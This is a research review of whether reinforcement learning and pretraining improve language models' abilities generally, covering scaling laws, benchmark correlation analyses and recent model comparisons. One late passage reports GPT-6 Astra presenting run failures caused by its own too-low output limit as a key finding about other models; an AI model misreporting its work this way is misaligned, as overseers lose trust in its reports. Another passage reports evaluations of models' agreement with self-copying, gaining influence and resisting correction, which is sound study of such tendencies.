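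Scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose. But in runs that used few problems per update, progress on outside tests stalled early while scores on the withheld problems kept improving. When the researchers trained one model on mathematics and code together, scores in each subject followed their own smooth curve, but we can't tell from this whether training on either would help with a third subject. Cheng and colleagues also studied other subjects, and their curves predicted scores less reliably in coding and planning than in mathematics.

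### The view that RL should come first

Amodei would keep pretraining and follow it with RL on more varied tasks. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* that RL may come too late if it starts after pretraining. A model that learns to predict text can lower its loss by picking up surface patterns. After seeing "5+3=8" and "2+1=3", it might learn that an equals sign follows a plus sign and a number, without learning to add. The researchers think that this makes a model's reasoning depend on the form in which each problem appeared in training, and that later RL cannot easily change this. If so, undoing some of pretraining's effects would improve the model.

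To separate reasoning from memory, they gave models easy programming tasks in two obscure languages, Brainf**k (BF), which has only eight commands, and Befunge, where a program runs along paths on a grid. The prompts explained the rules and included worked examples. The most useful comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which share a base model, according to Kourabi and Dylan Patel. GPT-4o is an ordinary chat model, while o1 went through extensive RL on reasoning.

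| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BF: print a two-letter word (ten examples) | 13% | 65% |
| BF: copy five characters | 0% | 95% |
| BF: sort five items | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word (ten examples) | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: factorial | 0% | 0% |

Both models could sort a list in Python, so the failures suggest that their skill depended on familiar syntax. These are 2024 models, and their scores don't show what current models can do. The test also doesn't show that next-token prediction was the cause, because it included no model trained by reward from the start. The most striking gain came from RL on top of ordinary pretraining, which fits Amodei's view better than Han's. That gain was also uneven, since o1 had no advantage in Befunge.

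The researchers base their case for starting with RL partly on the game of Go, in which DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from scratch and surpassed AlphaGo, which had first studied human games. They repeated the comparison on a small board. A player trained only by RL won 66% of its games against one that first imitated experts and then trained by RL with a mild penalty for departing from what it had learned. When the opponent's penalty was stricter, the RL-only player won 92%.

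The penalty matters because, as Han and colleagues accept, both players could eventually reach the same strategy without it. They say removing it is generally infeasible because language models then start to produce high-scoring gibberish. But Khatri and colleagues left the penalty out of ScaleRL and trained stably for 100,000 processor-hours.

In another experiment, a small Qwen model had to pick out vectors at right angles to a given one. RL alone raised its test accuracy from 89% to 93%, while SFT on answers without reasoning, followed by RL, lowered it to 80%. This is a good reason to be wary of that kind of SFT, but it is weak evidence against pretraining because the model that did best was also pretrained.

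Starting with RL is also difficult in practice, because an untrained network would almost never earn a reward. Han and colleagues suggest starting with artificial games that use few symbols and gradually making them more complex. They acknowledge that training on too narrow a range of games might not transfer to language. Their approach therefore needs variety as much as Amodei's does, but it couldn't draw on the variety of web text.

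### What the argument predicts

A developer could test Amodei's claim by giving several copies of a model the same amount of RL, spread over one kind of task for the first copy, ten for the next and a hundred for another. The developer would then test all the copies on kinds of task that none had practised. If Amodei is right, the copies with more varied training should do better, including on work that no program can check. If instead each copy improves only on tasks close to those it trained on, then adding environments increases the number of tasks that RL improves without making RL general.

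Results from a single training mixture can't show whether more varied tasks make RL more general. For example, the environment vendor Surge AI reports that RL on office tasks made a model better at coding. This is transfer, but it doesn't show that more variety would have produced more of it. How much the tasks differ also matters. Replicas of a hundred office programs might all teach the same skill, finding the right menu, and a model could master them without getting better at judging an argument.

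## How evenly more pretraining improves a model

Sutskever contrasts pretraining with RL on the premise that more pretraining made models better at everything "more or less uniformly". That could mean that every ability improves, or that all abilities improve by about the same amount. Experiments support the first claim well, with some exceptions, but mostly contradict the second. How unequal the gains are depends heavily on the training text.

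### Loss on other kinds of text

Some of the best early evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell smoothly as the models grew. Doubling the number of parameters lowered it by about 5%, as long as the model had enough text to learn from.

The models were trained only on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their loss on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web was a little higher than on the Reddit-linked pages, but the losses fell in parallel as the models grew. The researchers call this gap a roughly constant penalty for moving to a different kind of text, although their plot shows it growing very slowly. Models with the same training loss did about equally well on the other text, whether they were large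 and partway through training or smaller and fully trained.

This is close to what Sutskever described. If the loss on everything else falls along with the training loss, a developer can focus on lowering the training loss. But books, encyclopedia articles and web pages have a lot in common, so the experiment didn't test whether the pattern holds for less similar text. It also measured only prediction, and a model can get better at predicting chemistry textbooks without getting more chemistry questions right.

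### Predicting one loss from another

Later researchers tried more distant kinds of text. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets, one of which was entirely code, and measured each model's loss on the other datasets and on multiple-choice tests. They found that a simple formula connects the training loss to the loss on something else:

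$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{train}} - E_{\text{train}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

$E_{\text{train}}$ is the training loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. $E_{\text{test}}$ is the corresponding limit on the test loss for a model trained on that data. The researchers fit $K$ and $\kappa$ to the results. When $\kappa$ is 1, the relationship is a straight line, as Kaplan and colleagues had assumed. When $\kappa$ is below 1, equal reductions in the training loss bring larger and larger reductions in the test loss.

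For example, the researchers trained some models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages for which $E_{\text{train}}$ is 1.97. One of their tests was HellaSwag, where the task is to predict how an everyday scene continues. For this test, $K$ is 0.93, $\kappa$ is 1.08 and $E_{\text{test}}$ is 2.12. A model with a training loss of 2.97 is 1 above the floor, so its predicted loss on the correct HellaSwag answers is 0.93 + 2.12 = 3.05. If more training halves the distance to the floor, the predicted loss falls to 0.93 × 0.5<sup>1.08</sup> + 2.12 = 2.56.

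The table repeats the calculation for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and for the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The last row roughly matches where the researchers' formula places their biggest model, which had 3.3 billion parameters.

| Training loss | HellaSwag | MMLU science and mathematics | ARC-Easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.97 | 3.05 | 3.76 | 4.75 |
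| 2.47 | 2.56 | 3.04 | 3.72 |
| 2.22 | 2.33 | 2.54 | 2.91 |

Every column falls from the top row to the bottom, but by very different amounts. The typical probability that the model gives each token of the correct answer about doubles on HellaSwag, more than triples on MMLU and rises sixfold on ARC-Easy. The timing also differs, since the second step lowers the training loss half as much as the first but brings nearly 80% as much improvement on ARC-Easy.

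The figures in the ARC-Easy column are approximate. When the researchers used small models to predict how a large model would do on a new dataset, their better method was off by an average of 1.2% on HellaSwag and 10.2% on ARC-Easy.

Code was the clearest exception to parallel improvement. When the training text contained little or no code, the loss on code improved less and less as the loss on web text fell. The formula still fit, but it implied that a model could become very good at English without getting much better at programming. The researchers also estimated that even unlimited training on one dataset would leave a model well short of what it could reach by training directly on the other.

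### How the training text shapes the gains

The pattern of gains could come from the network or from the text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 saved versions of models, changing one thing at a time. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could read at once or the optimization settings had almost no effect on the relationship between one loss and another. Even replacing the transformer, the standard design, with a quite different one called Mamba made little difference. Changing the pretraining data, however, shifted the relationship substantially.

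They trained the same 417-million-parameter Llama model on each of three text collections, for about 8 billion tokens each time. C4 is general web text, and the Pile mixes academic papers, code and other sources. The first column of numbers shows the average loss on five collections of general text, and the others show losses on correct test answers. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

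| Training text | General text | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.18 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 predicted general text equally well on average. But the FineWeb-Edu model was far better on MMLU, while the C4 model was slightly better at everyday scenes and physical common sense. The size of the MMLU gap isn't reliable, since a slightly smaller Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 3.52 instead of 2.24. The three datasets still ranked in the same order at that size, and also with Mamba.

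The experiment suggests that a model improves most at what its training text covers well. It doesn't quite show that broader data produces more even gains, because the Pile is probably the most varied of the three collections and the model trained on it did not do best on any of these tests. Pretraining on most of the web would then help with most things because the web covers most things. This supports the suggestion by Dwarkesh Patel and Millidge that pretraining seems general largely because it includes so much free practice.

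Pachocki's loss curve for 13 OpenAI models shows loss only on the company's own code, so how to read it also depends on the mixture of training text. If the mixture stayed about the same from one model to the next, falling loss on code would be decent evidence of falling loss elsewhere. If OpenAI instead added a lot of code, it could get the same curve with much smaller gains on everything else.

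### Which gaps close as models grow

An average can also hide groups of subjects or people that gain less than others. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured this directly by tracking the ratio between two losses:

$$G(C) = \frac{L_{\text{other}}(C)}{L_{\text{baseline}}(C)} = \gamma\, C^{\Delta}$$

$C$ is the amount of computing used in pretraining, and $\gamma$ sets the initial gap. If $\Delta$ is negative, the weaker area catches up as computing grows. If $\Delta$ is positive, the weaker area falls further behind, even if it is improving. The researchers trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, using 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> arithmetic operations per model.

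The gaps between academic subjects mostly closed. With one of the datasets, the loss on MMLU's science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over the full range of compute, while the loss on its humanities questions fell from 3.16 to about 1.61. The ratio of the humanities loss to the science and mathematics loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03, which gives a $\Delta$ of about −0.05. The humanities improved much more, so the gains were uneven but made the model's abilities more even. If both losses had fallen by the same amount, the humanities would have stayed just as far behind.

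The subject groups also converged with the other two datasets, though not equally. A collection of openly licensed text, which includes many academic works and legal documents, brought every group to within 5% of science and mathematics. With a filtered web collection, the humanities were still 12% behind at the largest budget. Held and colleagues point out that web text contains little sound material on law and philosophy, which MMLU counts as humanities.

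More pretraining improved models on all the varieties of English tested, but not evenly. The researchers used comparable writing samples from ten countries or regions and compared each with American English. For each tenfold increase in compute, the gap narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5% for Canadian English and stayed about level for Singaporean English. It widened by 0.3 to 0.8% for Nigerian English and by 0.5 to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English. These changes are small compared with the overall improvement, but they accumulate. With the openly licensed text, the gaps for Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a percentage point of each other, and at the largest compute budget they were about 5% and 2%.

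The varieties that gained ground tended to be those with more English speakers online when linguists collected the samples, with a correlation of about 0.83. This again suggests that models improve most where training text is plentiful. When the researchers trained a small model on more text, it improved on all varieties in parallel, but when they made the model larger, the gaps between varieties changed. Training on more text may therefore improve a model more evenly than adding parameters, though the researchers tested this only on varieties of English.

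The final comparison measured inclinations instead of abilities, using 154 sets of questions that Anthropic had written to test whether a model agrees with statements associated with dangerous behaviour. With more pretraining, the models gave more probability to answers that favoured improving themselves, gaining influence or copying themselves. Their agreement with scheming or with resisting correction stayed flat or fell. So more pretraining doesn't strengthen every tendency found in the text. These were small base models choosing between written answers, so the result is weak evidence of how a deployed assistant would act.

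All of these results come from small models. The largest was trained with a ten-thousandth of the 10<sup>24</sup> operations now used to train ordinary open models, and the trends could change between those two scales.

### When test scores do not follow the loss

People usually judge progress by test scores, which follow the loss less reliably. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study of how models improve. Scores rose predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse, went up and down, were too noisy to show a pattern, stayed flat or suddenly jumped.

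This is weaker evidence against uniform improvement than it sounds. Lourie and colleagues checked whether scores fit a particular kind of curve, and scores on a test can rise a great deal without fitting it. A sudden jump, for example, is still an improvement, though it is hard to predict from smaller models.

Some of the irregularity also comes from the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on the same tests. On a common-sense quiz, scores went up and down in one group's results and rose smoothly in the other's, although the groups trained on some of the same text. The groups used different question formats and numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one group saw no trend because its models were too similar to each other, but the other group, which tested a wider range of models, did.

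A multiple-choice score can also hide steady progress. If the correct answer's probability rises from 5% to 15% while a wrong answer stays at 20%, the model has improved but its score hasn't changed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw something like this with a Mamba model that never beat guessing on a harder set of science questions, even though its loss on the correct answers fell smoothly. Held and colleagues found that the prompt format matters too. When they scored MMLU answers by their full text instead of only by their letters, compute explained 61% of the variation in loss instead of 28%, and the best accuracy barely changed.

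Some declines are real, though. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and reported the results in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). One winning task tells the model to redefine π as 462 and then asks for π's first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3, presumably because they had learned the usual value more thoroughly. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei and colleagues tried 11 of the winning tasks on still larger models, with up to 540 billion parameters. Only four tasks still got worse with size, while on six others performance fell and then recovered.

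More pretraining can also hurt a model when the text doesn't suit what the model will do later. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, pretrained models on text in different languages and then fine-tuned them to translate. More pretraining steadily improved the translations when the text suited the translation task. When the match was poorer, more pretraining sometimes made the translations worse, even as the loss on the translation data kept falling. A separate problem is that very long pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune.

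These cases show that more pretraining doesn't improve everything, but they don't show that declines are common. Held and colleagues call declines rare, and the contest's organizers had to ask the public to search for examples.

### Scores from thousands of models

Another approach is to compare released models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, gathered scores for about 7,000 models on six tests, which cover instruction-following, mixed reasoning puzzles, hard mathematics, graduate-level science, multi-step stories and broad academic knowledge. They estimated how well the best models do at each level of pretraining compute, using the 98th percentile so that a few odd results wouldn't distort the estimates.

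They also used principal component analysis to look for patterns across the tests. This method finds the weighted combination of scores on which models differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first three combinations accounted for about 95% of the variation. The first clearly rose with pretraining compute, while the other two were almost flat.

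This is the best support for Sutskever's phrase outside controlled experiments. It suggests that pretraining compute raises a model's general level of ability and has little effect on what the model is relatively good at. Researchers often call such a dimension a general factor, and whether it still dominates in newer models is a separate question. But a model moving along one dimension can still gain more points on some tests than on others. If the dimension gives mathematics three times the weight of stories, a model can move along it by gaining three points in mathematics for every point in stories.

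Another basic limitation of the analysis is that nearly all the models had gone through post-training. Developers with more computing power may also do better post-training, and we can't use the scores to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Many of the models were also variants of the same few base models, so there were far fewer than 7,000 independent pretraining runs.

Other results from the same study suggest that pretraining improves models less evenly. Base models scored close to the best post-trained models with the same pretraining compute on broad academic knowledge, but far below them on hard mathematics and instruction-following, so much of the progress on those two came after pretraining. It was also common for a base model to score lower than another that had used less compute.

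Progress over time was also uneven. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated best score on hard mathematics rose from 3% to 94% between the start and end of the data, while on the knowledge test it rose only from 15% to 52%. Post-training is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because developers also trained newer models of that size on more text. But the difference fits the idea that a small model can learn to do mathematics well and still lack the capacity to store many facts. In a smaller dataset that included leading commercial models, scores on graduate-level science rose with pretraining compute, but scores on two mathematics tests did not.

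### GPT-4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Developers rarely release a leading model that differs from an earlier one mainly in its pretraining. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, came fairly close. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who tried the model before its release, wrote that it had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. It was trained with SFT and RLHF but not with the RL on reasoning problems that OpenAI was already using in other models. Karpathy found everything "a little bit better" in ways that were hard to point to, such as word choice and understanding of nuance.

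The early scaling curve predicts roughly that. According to Kaplan and colleagues' formula, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, which a user might well experience as a slight improvement everywhere. But Karpathy's impression was informal, and when he asked the public to choose between unlabelled answers from the two models, most voters preferred GPT-4 on four of five prompts.

OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5*, compared the model with GPT-4o instead of the original GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored higher on all six tests in the main comparison, including a mathematics competition (36.7% against 9.3%), graduate-level science questions (71.4% against 53.6%) and a multilingual version of MMLU (85.1% against 81.5%). GPT-4o had different post-training, so these gains don't all come from scale. On the same mathematics competition, o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained with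 RL to reason, scored 87.3%. Ten times the pretraining improved mathematics without being aimed at it, but by much less than RL aimed at reasoning did.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a less informative test. It improved on Anthropic's earlier models across a broad range of tasks, and many people took this as evidence that larger pretraining runs still improve all abilities together. But outsiders have only inferred that the model is larger, because Anthropic has not published its size. Anthropic had also changed its post-training by then, and more varied RL could have produced broad gains too. Separating the two explanations would require giving the old and new base models the same post-training and comparing the results.

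### What "uniformly" can mean

The GPT-4.5 scores also show why it is hard to say whether gains are equal. In percentage points, the model gained about 27 on the mathematics competition, 18 on science and 4 on the multilingual test, so the largest gain was more than seven times the smallest. But the multilingual score started above 80% and had little room to rise. If we instead compare the number of mistakes, the model made 30% fewer in mathematics, 38% fewer in science and 19% fewer on the multilingual test. By this measure, science improved more than mathematics, and the largest gain was only twice the smallest. Neither measure is the correct one, so whether a model improved equally on different tests depends on which measure is used.

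The direction of change doesn't have this problem, because a score that rises on one measure also rises on the other. Sutskever's phrase is defensible if it means that more pretraining on broad text improves nearly everything, by amounts that differ with the subject and how well the text covers it. It would be wrong if it meant that a model's strengths and weaknesses keep the same proportions as it grows, since in Held and colleagues' experiments the humanities caught up with science while Nigerian English fell further behind. To match pretraining, RL therefore has to improve many abilities it doesn't directly train, but the gains don't have to be equal.

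## Whether models still improve on all tests together since reasoning training began

More pretraining improves nearly every ability a model has, though by unequal amounts. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with RL to reason at length before answering, and other developers soon followed. If this kind of training were replacing general improvement with narrow improvement, scores on different tests should have become less correlated. A model's mathematics score, for example, would predict its biology score less well than before. One small study reports such a weakening. Larger and newer collections of scores don't show it, but they can't establish that RL generalizes either.

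### How to measure whether scores move together

Models' scores can be put in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The correlation between two columns is 1 if the scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and negative if models that do better on one test tend to do worse on the other. Principal component analysis summarizes the correlations between all the pairs of tests.

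The method usually starts by rescaling the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance measures how widely the scores spread around their average.) With $k$ tests, the total variance is then $k$. It then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, with squared weights that add up to 1. That sum is the first component, and its share of the total variance is its variance divided by $k$. When the share is large and all the weights are positive, this component is the general factor. In the study of about 7,000 models, the general factor rose with pretraining compute.

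If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation $r$, the best weights are all equal, at $1/\sqrt{k}$ each. The variance of the weighted sum is then $1+(k-1)r$, so the first component's share is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

With four tests and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 2.5/4, or 62.5%. If the correlations differ, we can put their average into the formula to get a minimum share, because unequal weights may give a larger share than equal ones.

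The share also depends on the number of tests. A correlation of 0.5 gives a share of 75% with two tests but 54% with twelve, so comparing studies by their average correlations is safer.

Even a perfect correlation doesn't mean models improved equally on both tests, since one score could rise by thirty points whenever the other rises by one.

### Krakauer's rise and fall of the general factor

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) is the best-known evidence that scores on different tests have become less correlated. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models and divided 2019 to 2025 into four periods. For each period, he analysed the models that had scores on all four of these tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The last column of the table applies the formula to his average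 correlations.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share he reports | Share from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 93% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 57% |

The formula matches the first three shares to within rounding. The last reported share is above the 57% minimum, so some pairs of tests in that period correlated much more strongly than others.

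Krakauer attributes the peak to all the labs following one recipe at the time, training larger models on more text. Afterwards the labs began to specialize, and reasoning models did especially well on tests that reward a long search for an answer. If that is right, the general factor weakened just as RL became important.

But the last row is based on only four models. If two tests had a true correlation of 0.9, a sample of four models could easily show a correlation anywhere from about −0.45 to nearly 1. Chance also inflates the first component's share of the variance in small samples. For four unrelated tests, that share would be about 25% with thousands of models, but with four models it would average somewhere between half and two-thirds. So the reported 64% is compatible with either a strong general factor or none. Krakauer acknowledges that he could not run his significance test on this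 period and calls the result descriptive.

Another problem is that the four models may have been too similar in ability. If each score is the sum of a model's general ability and a quirk specific to that model and test, a correlation of 0.9 between tests means that general ability accounts for 90% of the variance and quirks for 10%. In a group of models whose general ability is only a third as spread out, the variance from ability is a ninth as large. It then equals the variance from quirks, and the correlation drops to 0.5. By the formula, the first component's share falls from 93% to 63%. The decline in the table is about that large, so a narrower range of ability could produce it without any change in how models learn.

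Krakauer's index of general ability, which runs from 0 for the weakest model to 100 for the strongest, suggests that the range did narrow. The period with the 92% share included Llama 2 70B Chat at 0 and GPT-4 at 58, while o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, both from the last period, scored 100. The newest models were also approaching the maximum score on some tests. He estimates that MMLU scores level off at about 94%, and when every model is close to the ceiling, the remaining differences are mostly noise.

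The earlier decline, from 92% to 80%, is based on more data. When Krakauer added GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. The decline happened between April and September 2024, before reasoning models came out, so reasoning training can't have caused it. Krakauer points to changes such as specialized fine-tuning for code. He didn't test whether the drop was larger than chance would produce. For a single pair of tests, a fall from 0.90 to 0.73 would not be unusual with so few models.

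When he pooled all the models with scores on the four tests, the first component's share stayed above 90% throughout and ended at 93%. He argues that the older models in the pool hide the recent decline. This is a fair objection, because a pool that runs from weak early models to strong recent ones will show high correlations almost regardless of what the recent ones are like. He therefore subtracted the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. This lowered the share on the five tests from 90% to 77%, but every correlation remained positive. He treats 77% as the current state of the field, but the calculation covers 19 models going back to 2023, so it can't show what changed after September 2024.

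Krakauer also reports trade-offs between abilities. After he removed the general factor from the five tests, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weak evidence that RL damages what it doesn't train, because removing the general factor produces most of the negative correlation by itself. Once you subtract a model's overall level, a score above that level on one test has to be balanced by lower scores elsewhere. With five equally correlated tests, the remaining correlations would all be exactly −0.25, even if improving at one thing never made a model worse at another. The pattern of correlations is more informative than their average. MATH and GPQA were still positively correlated, as were GSM8K and HumanEval, so the tests seem to form groups.

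### Larger and newer collections of scores

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes many more models, using a snapshot of the company Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard from 6 July 2026, nearly two years after o1-preview. The snapshot had 96 configurations with scores on each of twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as how much effort it puts into reasoning. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance.

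To decide how many components were real, Zhu compared the variance of each with what random numbers in a table of the same size would produce. Only the first exceeded this threshold. The second had a variance of 0.91, well below the required 1.57. Some models appear several times with different settings, which might have exaggerated the agreement between tests, but keeping one row per model made the general factor stronger.

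Part of that agreement comes from newer models being better at everything. Zhu adjusted for release date, using a version of the analysis that allowed three factors and counted only the variation that the tests have in common. The leading factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the drop is very uncertain (95% interval: −5 to 33 points). Even after the adjustment, the test against random numbers found only one factor.

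Zhu also tried to predict scores on each benchmark from scores on the other eleven. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of software tools. On these four, a model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance, while a prediction from three factors explained 81%. The three factors also improved predictions on most of the academic tests, but their advantage on the four work benchmarks disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. So a single number explains most of the differences between models, and additional factors may explain a little more.

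A few months earlier, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported a similar result, with one factor explaining 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. It used data from the same company, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also interprets the result less favorably to the models, suggesting that scores may agree partly because the benchmarks are so alike, and that testers may need to look for abilities that current benchmarks miss.

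*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews two studies from before reasoning models, which provide a rough baseline. Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 in a small sample of models in 2023, and Ilić and Gignac found 0.73 in a much larger one in 2024. Zhu's 0.79 is higher than both. The studies used different tests and models, and Zhu compared rankings instead of raw scores, so this doesn't prove that abilities have become more closely linked, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they have become less closely linked.

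### Epoch's index and "Claudiness"

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same agreement between tests to rank models. Epoch AI explains that the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number. Few models have taken all the tests, so Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is using models that were also tested on other benchmarks. A model gets a higher number for doing well on harder benchmarks, so the index can compare models that never took the same test.

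Epoch AI also measured the correlation between model rankings on pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The correlation is almost as high across categories as within them, as we would expect if a general factor explained most of the differences in models' scores. But some pairs had as few as five models in common. The range of release dates also affects the correlations a lot, as Epoch points out, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

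Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single capability score misses. Epoch used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated the missing scores from similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Epoch used different tests from Krakauer, and many more of them, so this isn't evidence of a fall from Krakauer's 92%. With many tests, the formula gives a share close to the average correlation, so a share of half suggests an average correlation of roughly 0.5.

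The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to tests where a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The writer couldn't interpret this combination until a colleague said it was Claude. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

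This component does not separate models with reasoning training from those without it. The five lowest-scoring models included the reasoning models GPT-5 and o4-mini, but also GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. The main difference Epoch found beyond general ability was therefore between companies. The companies' priorities, such as Anthropic's focus on coding and on models that act as agents, explain this more easily than a general effect of RL does.

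Newer models still show similar differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, using subject-specific versions of the index.

| Model | Overall index | Software engineering index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics index. These gaps are small, and Astra's overall lead means little on its own, because Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, score Fable 5.1 at 166 overall instead of 164, a difference as large as that lead. But Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows a similar weakness on a separate set of 206 professional tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked it first overall but described it as bad at software engineering.

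Other researchers have extended Epoch's index from one ability to four, and included people as well as models. The four abilities are solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, working as an agent, and answering the kinds of questions in older tests. Most people find the puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science, while many models do well on the science and struggle with the puzzles, so no single scale can rank them all correctly. The four-ability version predicted withheld scores much better than a single index did.

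This doesn't show that models have developed four separate abilities since RL became important. Some of the improvement comes from including people in the analysis, because their strengths differ from those of models. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of four abilities. One of those assumptions was that each new model in a family tends to be better than the last, so the results aren't independent evidence that models improve at everything.

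### Why correlated scores can't show that learning generalizes

Even if the general factor is as strong as ever, that might not mean that training a model on one thing makes it better at others. Epoch AI describes two scenarios that would produce nearly the same scores.

In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and each takes completely different work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

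For example, suppose each lab splits its RL budget equally among ten subjects, and practice in one subject never helps with another. When a lab doubles its budget, its scores rise in all ten. Richer labs also do better than poorer ones in all ten, and next year's models do better than this year's. Anyone who analysed the scores would find a large first component, even though nothing transferred between subjects.

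High correlations are therefore compatible with Amodei's view that varied RL generalizes, and also with Sutskever's view that RL helps only where developers aim it, as long as they aim it at most of what the tests cover. Falling correlations would be ambiguous too. In the contingent world, scores would become less correlated if one company put more money into coding and another into mathematics, even if RL never made a model worse at anything.

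Epoch AI thinks that Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents didn't also make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. This seems right. The evidence is weak because one ability can help with another without helping enough to produce the best score in the field. Like Dwarkesh Patel, Epoch also points to developers' spending on specialized RL environments, but that spending is consistent with either world.

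A better test would use an unusual task that no developer had trained for. If models with more general ability also did better on it, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Epoch AI also suspects that new benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the tests we hear about a biased sample.

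In the contingent world, models could keep improving on all tests for a long time, but developers would have to pay for every gain. If investment slowed, so would progress on everything that developers stopped training for. In the deep world, some of that progress would continue as a by-product of other work.

### Equal on the index, unequal at work

The index seems to miss something that matters about a model, because two models with nearly the same score can differ in how useful they are. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 nearly tie at the top of the index, but in Hong's November comparison on Epoch's own work, Astra averaged 65% and Fable averaged 17 points more.

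This doesn't show what caused the gap. Anthropic may have used more RL on similar office tasks, or OpenAI may have trained more specifically for benchmarks. The companies' pretraining text could also differ in ways that matter for this work, or Fable may be better at following the kind of instructions Epoch gives.

The gap may also be less stable than it looks. In October, the previous versions of both models tied at 65% on the test by Hong and colleagues, which Mantell and Stewart say used only 11 tasks. With so few tasks, a 60-point difference on three of them is enough to produce a 16-point gap overall.

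In the October test, Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program can easily check whether code runs, but it is much harder to check whether a researcher has noticed that a result is an artefact of the setup. We would expect this pattern if RL helped mainly with checkable work. But clearly defined tasks are often easier for people too, and Epoch had already removed one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, which left a harder set.

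## Whether reinforcement learning helps on tasks it did not train

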